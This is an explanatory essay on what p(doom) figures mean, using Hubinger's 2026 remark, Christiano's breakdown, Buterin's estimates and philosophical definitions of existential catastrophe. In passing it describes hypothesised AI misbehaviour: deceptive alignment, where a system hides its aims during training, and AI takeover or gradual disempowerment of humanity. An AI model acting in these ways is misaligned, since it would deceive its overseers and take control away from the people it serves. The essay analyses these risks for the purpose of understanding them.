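# What p(doom) Figures Estimate, and Why They Are Hard to Compare

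## What p(doom) is and what a full statement of it contains

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity. "Doom" has no agreed meaning, so people who see a figure given without a definition have to guess which outcome it refers to. AI researchers have shared these figures for years, mostly with one another, and the published ones range from under 0.01% to above 99%.

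The figure that reached the widest public came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.) On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on training research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, and of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for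 aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

By September 10 Coxon's post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger's reply made the affair much bigger than a resignation, because he was a senior employee, still in his job, who agreed publicly and gave odds. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the UK Treasury, cited him in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, according to the British radio station Gaydio. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". David Sacks, who chairs the US President's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's stock market listing paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Plenty of people read the post as marketing because the listing was weeks away and could have valued the company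 at $2 trillion.

### Where the term came from

Tim Tyler, a programmer, seems to have been the first to use the term "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and the risks of AI. He used it again there in 2010, with DOOM in capitals, while arguing that an organisation that raises money to prevent doom is a poor place to ask how likely doom is. Readers voted that comment down to minus four. Sixteen years later, Hubinger met with the same suspicion that Tyler had expressed.

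The term's history over the following decade is unclear. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used it in late 2021 in a published series of conversations with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about AI. A LessWrong user who searched for earlier uses found none between Tyler's and Shah's. Shah may have coined it independently, or researchers may already have been using it in private.

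OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and that spring and summer Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, began to warn the public about AI. Journalists started asking for numerical estimates of the risk. That May, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reported an estimate by Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI. The figure was for an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, which is a different outcome from everyone dying. By December the *New York Times* had published an article on the term "p(doom)", and within weeks Isaac King had posted a list of its ambiguities on LessWrong and urged people to stop using it. The term had spread beyond discussions of AI by 2024, when an Australian rock band named its record label after it.

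Still, most people had never heard of the idea before September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic among millions who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. The morning after Hubinger's reply, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explained p(doom) to general readers and warned that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

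### Credence

Hubinger's 10% (0.1) is a credence, which is how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. It is not a measured frequency, because nobody has observed many civilisations build superintelligence and counted how many died.

An urn explains credences better here than betting, which philosophers often use, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. If an urn holds 100 balls, 10 of them red, a person whose credence in an event is 10% considers the event exactly as likely as drawing a red ball without looking. If they think drawing red is more likely than the event, their credence is below 10%. One can find their credence by changing the number of red balls until the two seem equally likely to them.

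A person's credences must be consistent with each other, so their credence that something will happen and their credence that it won't must add up to 1. They must also consider a broad outcome at least as probable as any narrower outcome it includes. Their probability for AI-caused catastrophe of any kind, for example, must be at least as high as their probability for AI-caused extinction. Someone who gives 10% to extinction therefore has a quite different level of alarm from someone who gives 10% to catastrophe.

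Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that people should not state a credence about an event with no precedent. Journalists and other non-technical people hear 10% from an "alignment science lead" and take it for an expert estimate, he argues, yet nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Hinton partly agrees, though he gives a figure himself (10% to 20%). He told CNN, in remarks that Scribner quotes, that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

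Gold is right about how the public hears the number, but the conclusion that people should therefore not state one is weaker. Someone who thinks the risk deserves no attention also assigns it a probability, a very low one, with no better track record to support it. That estimate is still part of their reasoning even if they refuse to write it down.

Events will not quickly show which forecaster is right either. Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction by 2036 a probability of 10%, another gives it 0.1%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so the evidence favours the second by a ratio of only about 1.11 to 1. An observer who began at 50-50 between them should move to roughly 53-47 in favour of the second. Extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, and ten years of survival would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate.

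### Conditional probability

Many statements about AI risk contain an "if", and the "if" changes what the number means. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Mathematicians write it P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", and define it as

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Among the futures in which B happens, P(A | B) is the share in which A also happens. Rearranging the formula gives P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B), which people use to build an estimate out of steps.

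In July 2023, Bengio combined several estimates to reach a probability of about 20% for a catastrophic result. One was a 50% probability that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. Another was a probability above 50% that AI, or humans using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. This second figure makes most sense as conditional on such AI existing. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 25%, a little over his answer, and presumably his other inputs account for the difference. A headline writer could accurately quote either "over 50%" or "about 20%" from the same reasoning.

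A person can also state only the conditional. In a September 2026 statement that Axios quoted, Christiano said he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if people build it "without more robust alignment". Someone could agree with this and still have a p(doom) near zero if they thought superintelligence was centuries away, or that better alignment methods would certainly arrive first.

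A low figure can be as hard to interpret as a high one. One LessWrong commenter understood Joshua Achiam of OpenAI to put the probability that misaligned AGI kills all humans by 2032 at about one in a million, and wanted to know why. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.) Achiam might expect AGI to arrive after 2032, or expect it by then but think the much smarter systems that could take over will come later. He might also think that misalignment will be too mild to matter much, or that a takeover could leave survivors. Any of these could be the main reason for the low figure, and they have very different implications for someone who expects AGI in 2028. So the commenter also asked Achiam for the conditional probability of a violent takeover by misaligned AI, given AGI by 2032.

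It is easy to confuse the probability of a catastrophe from one cause with that cause's share of all catastrophes. On another LessWrong page, a writer gave a figure of about 60% for an existential catastrophe (extinction, or another permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could hold) from deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training to hide different aims. A reader asked whether this meant a 60% chance that such a catastrophe happens, or that deceptive alignment is the cause in 60% of the futures in which AI causes a catastrophe of some kind. The reader had in mind a total risk from AI of 10% this century, so the second reading gives a 6% risk from deceptive alignment, a tenth of the first.

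### The five parts of a complete estimate

A figure that another person can compare with their own needs five things stated alongside it.

A full statement of p(doom) specifies an outcome. This could be, for example, extinction, meaning the death of all humans, or AI takeover, in which AI systems decide how the world is run whether or not people die. Loose wording can quickly broaden the outcome. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, backed Coxon on the same night as Hubinger, but wrote of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", where the phrase in brackets covers an unknown number of other possibilities.

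A full statement of p(doom) needs to list which causes count. One is misalignment, where an AI system might kill people in pursuit of aims its makers did not intend. Another is misuse, where people might, for example, use AI to design a pathogen that causes a pandemic. Someone who counts only misalignment should give a lower figure than someone who counts both, even if they agree about everything else.

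A full statement of p(doom) needs a time window. Without an end date, a forecast of catastrophe can never turn out wrong, because the catastrophe could still happen later.

A full statement of p(doom) needs to say what it assumes about policy and the choices people make. Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction by 2036 has a probability of 15% if companies keep racing and 1% if governments agree to a halt, and she gives the halt a 30% chance. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 1%, or 10.8%. She could truthfully tell one interviewer 15% and another 11%, so she has to tell each of them what the figure assumes. The 15% is conditional on companies continuing to race, while the 11% assumes no particular policy and averages over what governments might do.

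The last part is whether the figure is an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence. An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own reasoning alone. An all-things-considered credence is what they believe after giving weight to other people's views and to the chance of being wrong. A researcher whose own arguments lead her to 40%, but who respects colleagues at 5%, might settle on 20% when she has to act. She could sincerely report either 40% or 20% as her p(doom).

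Four of the parts fit inside the brackets:

P(outcome from these causes, by this date, given this assumption)

The formula doesn't show what kind of belief P expresses, that is, which evidence the person has let into the estimate, so the person has to state this in words beside it. Here is an invented example of a complete statement: "My independent impression is that misaligned AI has a 12% chance of killing every human by the end of 2036, if no government limits the training of more capable systems."

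Even a news story can give the outcome, cause, time window and policy assumption behind an estimate in a single bar chart. Scribner reproduced one, with data from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, showing experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. The estimates range from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. Because "catastrophic harm" can fall far short of extinction, the 21.5% does not imply that these experts are twice as worried as Hubinger, whose figure is 10%.

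### Hubinger's sentence against the five

Hubinger wrote a reply on X, not an entry for a forecasting tournament, so nobody should expect it to contain all five parts. It is a useful example because it is short and half complete.

He gave the outcome as "kill all humans", so the event would not have happened if a few thousand people survived somewhere. Interconnects, an AI newsletter that calls estimates of annihilation useless, granted that he had been clear on this point. He also gave a time window, "within the next decade", which runs from September 2026 to September 2036, although Axios opened its report with "this decade".

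Hubinger's figure of ">10%" is a lower bound. Credences of 11% and 90% both satisfy it, so readers can't tell from the post where he would put the risk. The television station KEYT misreported the chance as under 10%.

The sentence names no cause more specific than "AI", so it is unclear whether a pandemic counts if terrorists design it with a chatbot's help. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) relayed the BBC's report that Hubinger had not explained how humans might die. According to Gaydio, he was slightly more specific elsewhere on X, where he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising as AI systems build smarter versions of themselves. That points towards misalignment but does not rule out people getting hold of such a system and misusing it.

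Hubinger stated no assumption about policy. His 10% may already allow for treaties, pauses and better alignment research, or it may describe what happens if the companies carry on as they are. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added an assumption in her opening sentence, which says the 10% applies "without proper safeguards". This is a natural guess, given Hubinger's complaint that no plan yet exists, but it turns an unconditional figure into a conditional one. If he had averaged over futures with and without good safeguards, his figure for the futures without them would be higher than 10%.

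Nor can a reader tell which kind of belief he was reporting. "I personally think" looks at first like the mark of an independent impression. More likely the adverb separates Hubinger from his employer, and a person can personally hold a view that they have already adjusted for what everyone else thinks. With the gaps left open, his estimate reads:

P(all humans dead from AI, by routes not specified, by September 2036, given an assumption not stated) > 10%

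## Which outcomes count as doom

Hubinger at least specified that his 10% was for extinction. But Axios, in its report on the September panic, gave his figure a few lines after citing odds of 10%, 20% and higher for "AI catastrophe", as if the estimates were comparable.

The more technical term "x-risk", short for existential risk, has the same problem. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses it only for extinction by AI. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses it for extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The choice affects arguments as well as figures. Gowers, a mathematician, reasons that if mathematicians could cut x-risk by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is 0.1% of everyone alive, so the calculation works only if x-risk means that everyone dies, which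 excludes outcomes where people survive under an AI's rule.

### How the outcomes fit together

People who talk about doom usually mean one or more of seven outcomes: the death of all humans, the death of most humans, the death of a tenth of humans, an AI takeover with survivors, gradual disempowerment, a permanent dictatorship, and the collapse of civilisation.

The death tolls nest inside each other, provided "a tenth" means "at least a tenth". If everyone dies then most people have died, and if most people have died then at least a tenth have. So

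P(all dead) ≤ P(most dead) ≤ P(at least a tenth dead)

A common threshold for a global catastrophe, including in forecasting tournaments, is the death of a tenth of humanity, which is over 800 million people. Someone could reasonably give a 1% probability to extinction and a 20% probability to a catastrophe that meets this threshold.

Civilisation collapses when governments, industry and trade stop working across the world. Extinction would include collapse, so collapse must be at least as probable as extinction. Collapse only partly overlaps with the smaller death tolls, because a war could kill a tenth of humanity while most governments kept working. Survivors of a collapse might also rebuild, in which case it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

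The remaining outcomes concern who is in control, and any of them could happen without deaths. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, and a lasting AI takeover is one form of it. Gradual disempowerment is the slow form. It may end with AI systems deciding how the world is run, which is a takeover by result even if no AI system seized power. Many people use "takeover" only for a seizure, so it is worth asking which meaning is intended. In a permanent dictatorship, a person or small group uses AI to hold power permanently. This is not an AI takeover, because humans still decide how the world is run, even though very few of them do.

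Takeover and extinction overlap, but neither contains the other. AI systems could take over and leave people alive. Terrorists could wipe out humanity with a pathogen that AI helped them design, and then nobody would be running the world, human or machine. So neither figure bounds the other. One person can consistently give 30% to takeover and 5% to extinction, and another can give the reverse. The rule for combining them is

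P(takeover or extinction) = P(takeover) + P(extinction) − P(both)

and without the last term all anyone can say is that the answer lies somewhere between the larger figure and the sum of the two.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a takeover with survivors isn't stable, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way of those who hold power end up dead. Christiano disagrees. He thinks AI systems may well care about humans a little, perhaps because their values are complicated and messy, and that this could be enough for people to survive. He therefore needs separate probabilities for takeover and extinction, whereas the commenter can use one number for both because nearly every takeover would end in extinction.

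### Christiano's 2023 breakdown

People often asked Christiano how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. In 2023 he answered on LessWrong with a separate figure for each version of the question: 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.

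The 22% and the 20% are both sums, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces their parts. The 22% consists of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. The 20% consists of 11% for deaths from a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a war or terrorism that AI has made more destructive.

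Christiano's 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for messing up in some other way while technology changes very fast. His examples of other ways were people driving themselves crazy, making unwise commitments, or creating a permanent dystopia, which would include a permanent dictatorship. He could not have added the 22% for takeover directly to the 20% for mass death, because both include the 11% for takeovers that kill most people.

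The same figures fit in a grid, with the missing cells filled in by subtraction:

| | AI takes over | AI does not take over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most humans die | 11% | 9% | 20% |
| Most humans live, but the future is spoiled | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| The future is not spoiled | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| Total | 22% | 78% | 100% |

More than half of Christiano's 46% comes from futures in which most people are still alive, so a headline calling it a 46% chance of death would more than double his estimate of that risk. The 11% in the top left corner is the figure closest to the 10 to 20% that Bove reported that May. Someone replying to Christiano similarly imagined that many humans would go on to live reasonable lives in about half of takeovers, which lowered their probability of everyone dying from 30% to between 15% and 20%.

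The zero is there because Christiano included his whole takeover figure in the 46%. He treated every takeover as spoiling the future, however well the AI systems look after people.

Christiano applied the ten-year limit to the 20% and the 46% but not to the 22%, so the grid is not fully consistent. A takeover thirty years after powerful AI would count towards the 22% but not the 46%, even though the 46% includes the whole 22%. When a reader asked about this, he replied that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two.

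Another reader noticed that, because of the ten-year limit, dividing 11% by 22% can understate the share of takeovers that kill most humans. The 11% includes only deaths within ten years, while the 22% has no such limit. The division gives 50%, but if there were a further 3% chance of a takeover that kills most people after the ten years, the share would be 14/22, or 64%.

By "most" humans dying, Christiano meant more than half. But when he built the 46%, he relabelled the 9% for this outcome as an "additional extinction probability", which he later agreed was imprecise. A war that killed 60% of humanity would belong in the 9%, but it might not spoil the future forever.

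Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% on one day and 66% on another. At that precision, the difference between 22% and 20% is not meaningful, but the 46% figure is higher than the 20% figure because it counts more outcomes, so that gap would remain even on a day when he felt gloomier. These figures all account for realistic efforts to avoid a takeover, and he gave a higher figure for a world that made no such efforts.

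### Buterin's 12%

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a much lower p(doom), with a quite different mix of outcomes. According to a LessWrong commenter's notes on his interview with the podcast *Doom Debates*, he gave about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. Extinction by 2050 is one kind of doom, so it makes up at least about 75% (9/12) of his total.

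Extinction makes up a far smaller share of Christiano's total. Outcomes where most humans die account for only 20 of his 46 percentage points, or 43%. The commenter guessed that everyone dies in fewer than 70% of those outcomes, which would make extinction about 30% of Christiano's total. The commenter's own figures were 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, a share of 17%. They thought Buterin was overconfident that doom, if it came, would come quickly and kill everyone.

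On the headline figures Christiano looks nearly four times as worried as Buterin, at 46% against 12%. For extinction, using the commenter's guess, it is at most about 14% against 9%. Most of the apparent disagreement was about which other outcomes to include and how likely those were. (The time windows don't match either, since 2050 could fall before or after the end of Christiano's ten years.)

Buterin's figures leave at most three percentage points for every other kind of doom, including extinction after 2050. That is surprisingly little, because he has long worried about one of the others. A profile in Fortune (2023) listed keeping humans from ending up "as pets to machine overlords" among the problems he was trying to solve. Readers can't tell from the 12% whether he now thinks this outcome is unlikely, or thinks it is fairly likely but doesn't count it as doom.

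### Survivors in a habitat, and comfortable pets

Suppose AI systems kill 99.9999% of humanity and keep the other 8,000 or so people alive in a sealed habitat. Almost everyone would call this doom, but a forecaster's 20% estimate for extinction would not include it. A 20% estimate for "most humans dead" would include it, and so would an estimate for AI takeover.

One argument on the Effective Altruism Forum is that an AI system might spare some humans because doing so would take few resources and would signal to other superintelligences that it is willing to cooperate. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of an AI killing at least 99.9999% of people and, if that happened, a 50% chance that the AI would leave a few alive. Their probability of literal extinction is 10%. The same view of how dangerous AI is could therefore give a p(doom) of 20% or 10%, depending on which outcome counts as doom.

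A reader of Christiano's post described a case that is harder to classify. The AI leaves a few people alive, but not enough to sustain a population, and humanity dies out when they die of old age. This is extinction, but it takes perhaps eighty years, so a forecast with a ten-year window would exclude it.

Suppose AI systems take control without killing anyone, stop people from building a rival AI or settling space, and otherwise leave them alone, and everyone becomes healthier and richer. A definition of doom based on deaths would exclude this outcome, but it is clearly an AI takeover, so Christiano's 46% would include it. People who agree on every fact about this future can still disagree about whether it is doom, because whether a comfortable life under AI rule is bad is a question about value.

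### Losing control slowly

Humanity could also lose control gradually, over decades. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI systems never plot together to seize power and each one does what its users ask.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but they put more weight on the less visible fact that economies and states cannot run without human work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and people have money mainly because their work is worth paying for. If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, wages disappear, and so does most of the reason to produce things for people. Companies that insist on keeping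 humans in charge lose business to competitors that don't.

A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would similarly have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as is already true of some states funded mainly by oil revenue. Rulers have also always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and automated forces would remove that check. In culture, an ideology that destroys its followers has tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human followers.

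Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If the state shares out the wealth that AI creates, people have an income again, but it comes from a state that no longer depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and they distinguish two degrees. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic power shrinks towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming by the usual measures, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This could lead to human extinction even if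 no one decides to kill people.

The process is hard to place among the seven outcomes because it begins as a loss of influence that many people might not notice and could end decades later with everyone dead. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in itself. A forecaster who counts only deaths would include the process only if it reached that last stage, and one with a short time window might leave it out.

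Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk is about how a catastrophe comes about, not what the catastrophe is. On the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from superintelligence is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her example is a world in 2040 with four problems, none of which would have to end civilisation by itself: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, AI-run networks of hijacked devices attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens.

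So accumulative risk adds a new route to doom but not a new outcome. If Kasirzadeh convinces someone who had considered only sudden catastrophes, that person should raise their p(doom) without changing what they mean by it. But some definitions exclude the slow route. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Read strictly, this excludes a gradual decline, however badly it ends.

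Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are easily confused. Kasirzadeh's accumulative route requires a triggering event and a collapse, while the route in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires neither, and growth could continue throughout. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under the heading "gradual loss of control". It defines the heading by a build-up of disruptions and a triggering event, but illustrates it with a scenario in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live. Forecasters asked about "gradual loss of control" will probably give different figures depending on which of the two they picture.

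Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts describe a society that slides towards catastrophe with no serious opposition, and that feedback in each only makes things worse. He expects interpretation, protest and conflict to counteract this slide, perhaps well before the most advanced AI arrives, so he thinks either scenario is unlikely to unfold as written.

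Jedlička's point that people have reversed many trends in history is a good objection to a high probability, though a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether humans would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politicians and the public who might resist, and that AI-equipped security forces could head off unrest before it had any effect. This shows how resistance could fail but not that it would, so the objection still stands. It bears on how likely gradual disempowerment is and leaves open whether it would count as doom.

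### What people say they count

A poll on the Effective Altruism Forum listed scenarios from worst to mildest and asked readers to pick the mildest one they would still call doom. The scenarios near the worst end included extinction and an AI that keeps about a thousand people on a space station forever. Milder ones included an AI that takes control after a tenth of humanity has died and, milder still, bloodless takeovers with rising welfare. The mildest was a world where everyone is much better off but inequality has grown. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom.

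That is about 17 people, all self-selected readers, so the poll can't show what AI researchers or the public mean by "doom". One reader complained that the questions were confused, and the poll's author accepted that not everyone would rank the scenarios in the same order. Still, the poll is evidence that even people who discuss AI risk as a hobby or a job don't share a definition. Most of these respondents didn't count permanent disempowerment as doom, though the literature generally treats it as an existential catastrophe.

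The poll also asked for probabilities, assuming someone builds AGI. The median was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life (12 answers) and 15% for disempowerment without such a catastrophe, although some of the later questions drew only five to seven answers. The typical respondent didn't count disempowerment as doom, so the author reported a median p(doom) of 15%. Counting disempowerment would have roughly doubled that figure.

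The difference was much larger for one respondent, who gave 15% to mass loss of life and another 60% to disempowerment. They rated disempowerment so likely because they found it hard to imagine a vastly smarter system taking direction from humans in the long run. Their p(doom) is 15% if doom means only mass loss of life and 75% if it also includes disempowerment.

### Alice and Bob

A LessWrong commenter invented a conversation to show how two people with similar beliefs can misunderstand each other's p(doom). Alice tells Bob that hers is 90%, by which she means that disempowerment is very likely. She isn't especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Bob also thinks disempowerment is very likely, but he assumes she is talking about extinction and asks why AI would kill everyone.

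In a hypothetical conversation, Alice asks Bob for his p(doom). Bob says about 5%, meaning extinction, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice takes the 5% as his estimate for disempowerment, which he actually puts at 95%, higher than she does.

Their forecasts are nearly the same. They disagree about whether building AI is worth losing control of the future, but neither of them has mentioned this. If they stop there, each will think the other has misjudged how AI will turn out.

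## Definitions that describe an event and definitions that judge its value

Alice and Bob could have avoided their misunderstanding if each had named an event, such as everyone dying or humans permanently losing control. A descriptive definition specifies an event like these and leaves open how good or bad it is. Under an evaluative definition, an event counts as doom because of how much value it destroys. Most definitions of "existential catastrophe", the term researchers often prefer to "doom", are evaluative. Two people who share an evaluative definition can therefore agree on everything that will happen and still give very different probabilities, because they disagree about how much value would be lost.

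### One forecast, three figures

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to an AI takeover that kills everyone, 30% to a takeover after which humans live well, and 60% to a good future that humans run themselves. She also thinks that AI systems capable of taking over would probably be conscious and have lives worth having. Her p(doom) depends on what she values:

| Future | Probability | If humans must govern themselves | If what matters is how well people live | If human and AI lives matter equally |
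|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, everyone dies | 10% | doom | doom | probably not doom |
| AI takeover, humans live well | 30% | doom | not doom | probably not doom |
| Good future run by humans | 60% | not doom | not doom | not doom |
| p(doom) | | 40% | 10% | about 2% |

If she thinks a future without human self-government is worth little, she counts both kinds of takeover as doom, and her figure is 40%. If she cares about how people's lives go and not about who is in charge, she counts only extinction as doom, and her figure is 10%.

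If she cares equally about human and AI lives, she can think the death of every human would be a terrible crime and still not call it doom, because most of the good lives in the future would still be lived. Her figure is then close to zero, but not quite zero, because she might be wrong about the AI systems. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that a takeover would fill the future with machines that feel nothing, or that suffer, her p(doom) is 5% of 40%, or 2%.

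### Extinction as the whole definition

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves examines ways to define the term and finds problems with nearly all of them. She starts with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Humans might also evolve into a different species or give way to equally intelligent and sentient successors, and neither would have to be bad. She therefore changes the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

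If sentient AI systems killed every human, this would not be an existential catastrophe under the amended definition, although it is the event to which Hubinger gave a probability above 10%. Greaves adds in a footnote that even a takeover by AI that feels nothing might not qualify, if that AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

Her main objection is that a definition limited to extinction leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad. A nuclear war could reduce humanity to a small population that farms for subsistence and never rebuilds. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to rule the world permanently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the same objection in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), using the example of a regime that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture and the last humans starve. If existential catastrophe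 means extinction, the catastrophe is the supervolcano, even though the regime had ruined the future long before.

Some people deny that human extinction would be enormously bad. On some views in population ethics, nothing is lost when a happy person never comes to exist. People who think preventing suffering is far more important than creating happiness may reach a similar conclusion, as may those who focus on the harm humans do to other animals. For most of her survey, Greaves sets these views aside and assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad. She uses it as a benchmark, so that an existential catastrophe is anything about as bad or worse. Anyone who rejects her assumption would need a different benchmark, which she does not specify.

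### Actual value and expected value

Greaves next considers defining an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This definition covers the dictatorship only if it turns out to be permanent. People who watched it seize power could not know whether they had just seen an existential catastrophe, because that would depend on events centuries later.

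The definition can also cover trivial acts. Greaves imagines helping someone across the road. The delay changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, and a century later this leads to a permanent dictatorship. Under the definition, helping the pedestrian would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but doubts that classifying the act this way does any harm, since nobody could have foreseen the result.

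Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys "a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. If a good future is worth 100 and a ruined one is worth 0, a 90% chance of the good one has an expected value of 90. Helping someone across the road does not change the expected value, but a dictatorship that will probably last sharply reduces it as soon as it takes power.

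Expected value also depends on what people know, so a definition based on it can count learning bad news as an existential catastrophe. In a case that Greaves calls Secret lock-in, a dictatorship has AI technology that makes it permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Suppose everyone else hopes to overthrow it and puts the chance at 50%, which gives the future an expected value of 50. When they discover the truth, the expected value falls to 0, so the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe even though it did no damage. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) raises a similar worry. If any steep fall in expected value is enough, then learning that the universe is much smaller than astronomers thought could be an existential catastrophe.

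Greaves deals with this by including only the losses that an event causes, not those it merely reveals. To do so, she uses counterfactual imaging, which takes each possible world and changes only whether the discovery happens, along with whatever the discovery would cause. A world in which people could overthrow the regime remains one in which they could, even if they now have misleading evidence that they can't. The expected value stays at 50, so the discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe. Conditional probability can't distinguish the losses an event causes from those it reveals. Conditioning on the discovery lowers the expected value because the regime nearly always is permanent in the futures where people find evidence that it is.

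Her preferred definition is an event that causes the "permanent loss" of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She says that fraction might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

Read literally, this definition can give forecasters a p(doom) of about zero because they are almost certain of a takeover. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0, and a takeover with survivors 5. Someone who gives this takeover a 10% chance, and a good future the other 90%, starts from an expected value of 90.5. The takeover would cut that to 5, a loss of 94%, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Someone who gives the takeover a 99% chance, and a good future the other 1%, starts from only 5.95. The takeover would again leave 5, but the loss would be 16%, which is below either threshold. Greaves herself notes, more generally, that a bad outcome that is already almost certain may not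 qualify. Measuring the loss from an earlier date, when the future looked better, could fix this, but forecasters would then have to say which date they used.

### Potential

Most of the literature refers to lost potential instead of lost value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one that could either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) changed the second half to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". (The journal version appeared in 2013, so people cite it under either year.) Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) has the shortest version, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

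The word "desirable" made explicit a value judgement that Bostrom had already faced in 2002. One of his categories, "shrieks", covered technologically advanced futures that achieve only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. He admitted that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. He pointed out that if a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now, then even a smooth transition to a wonderful world eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because most of those people would die before it came.

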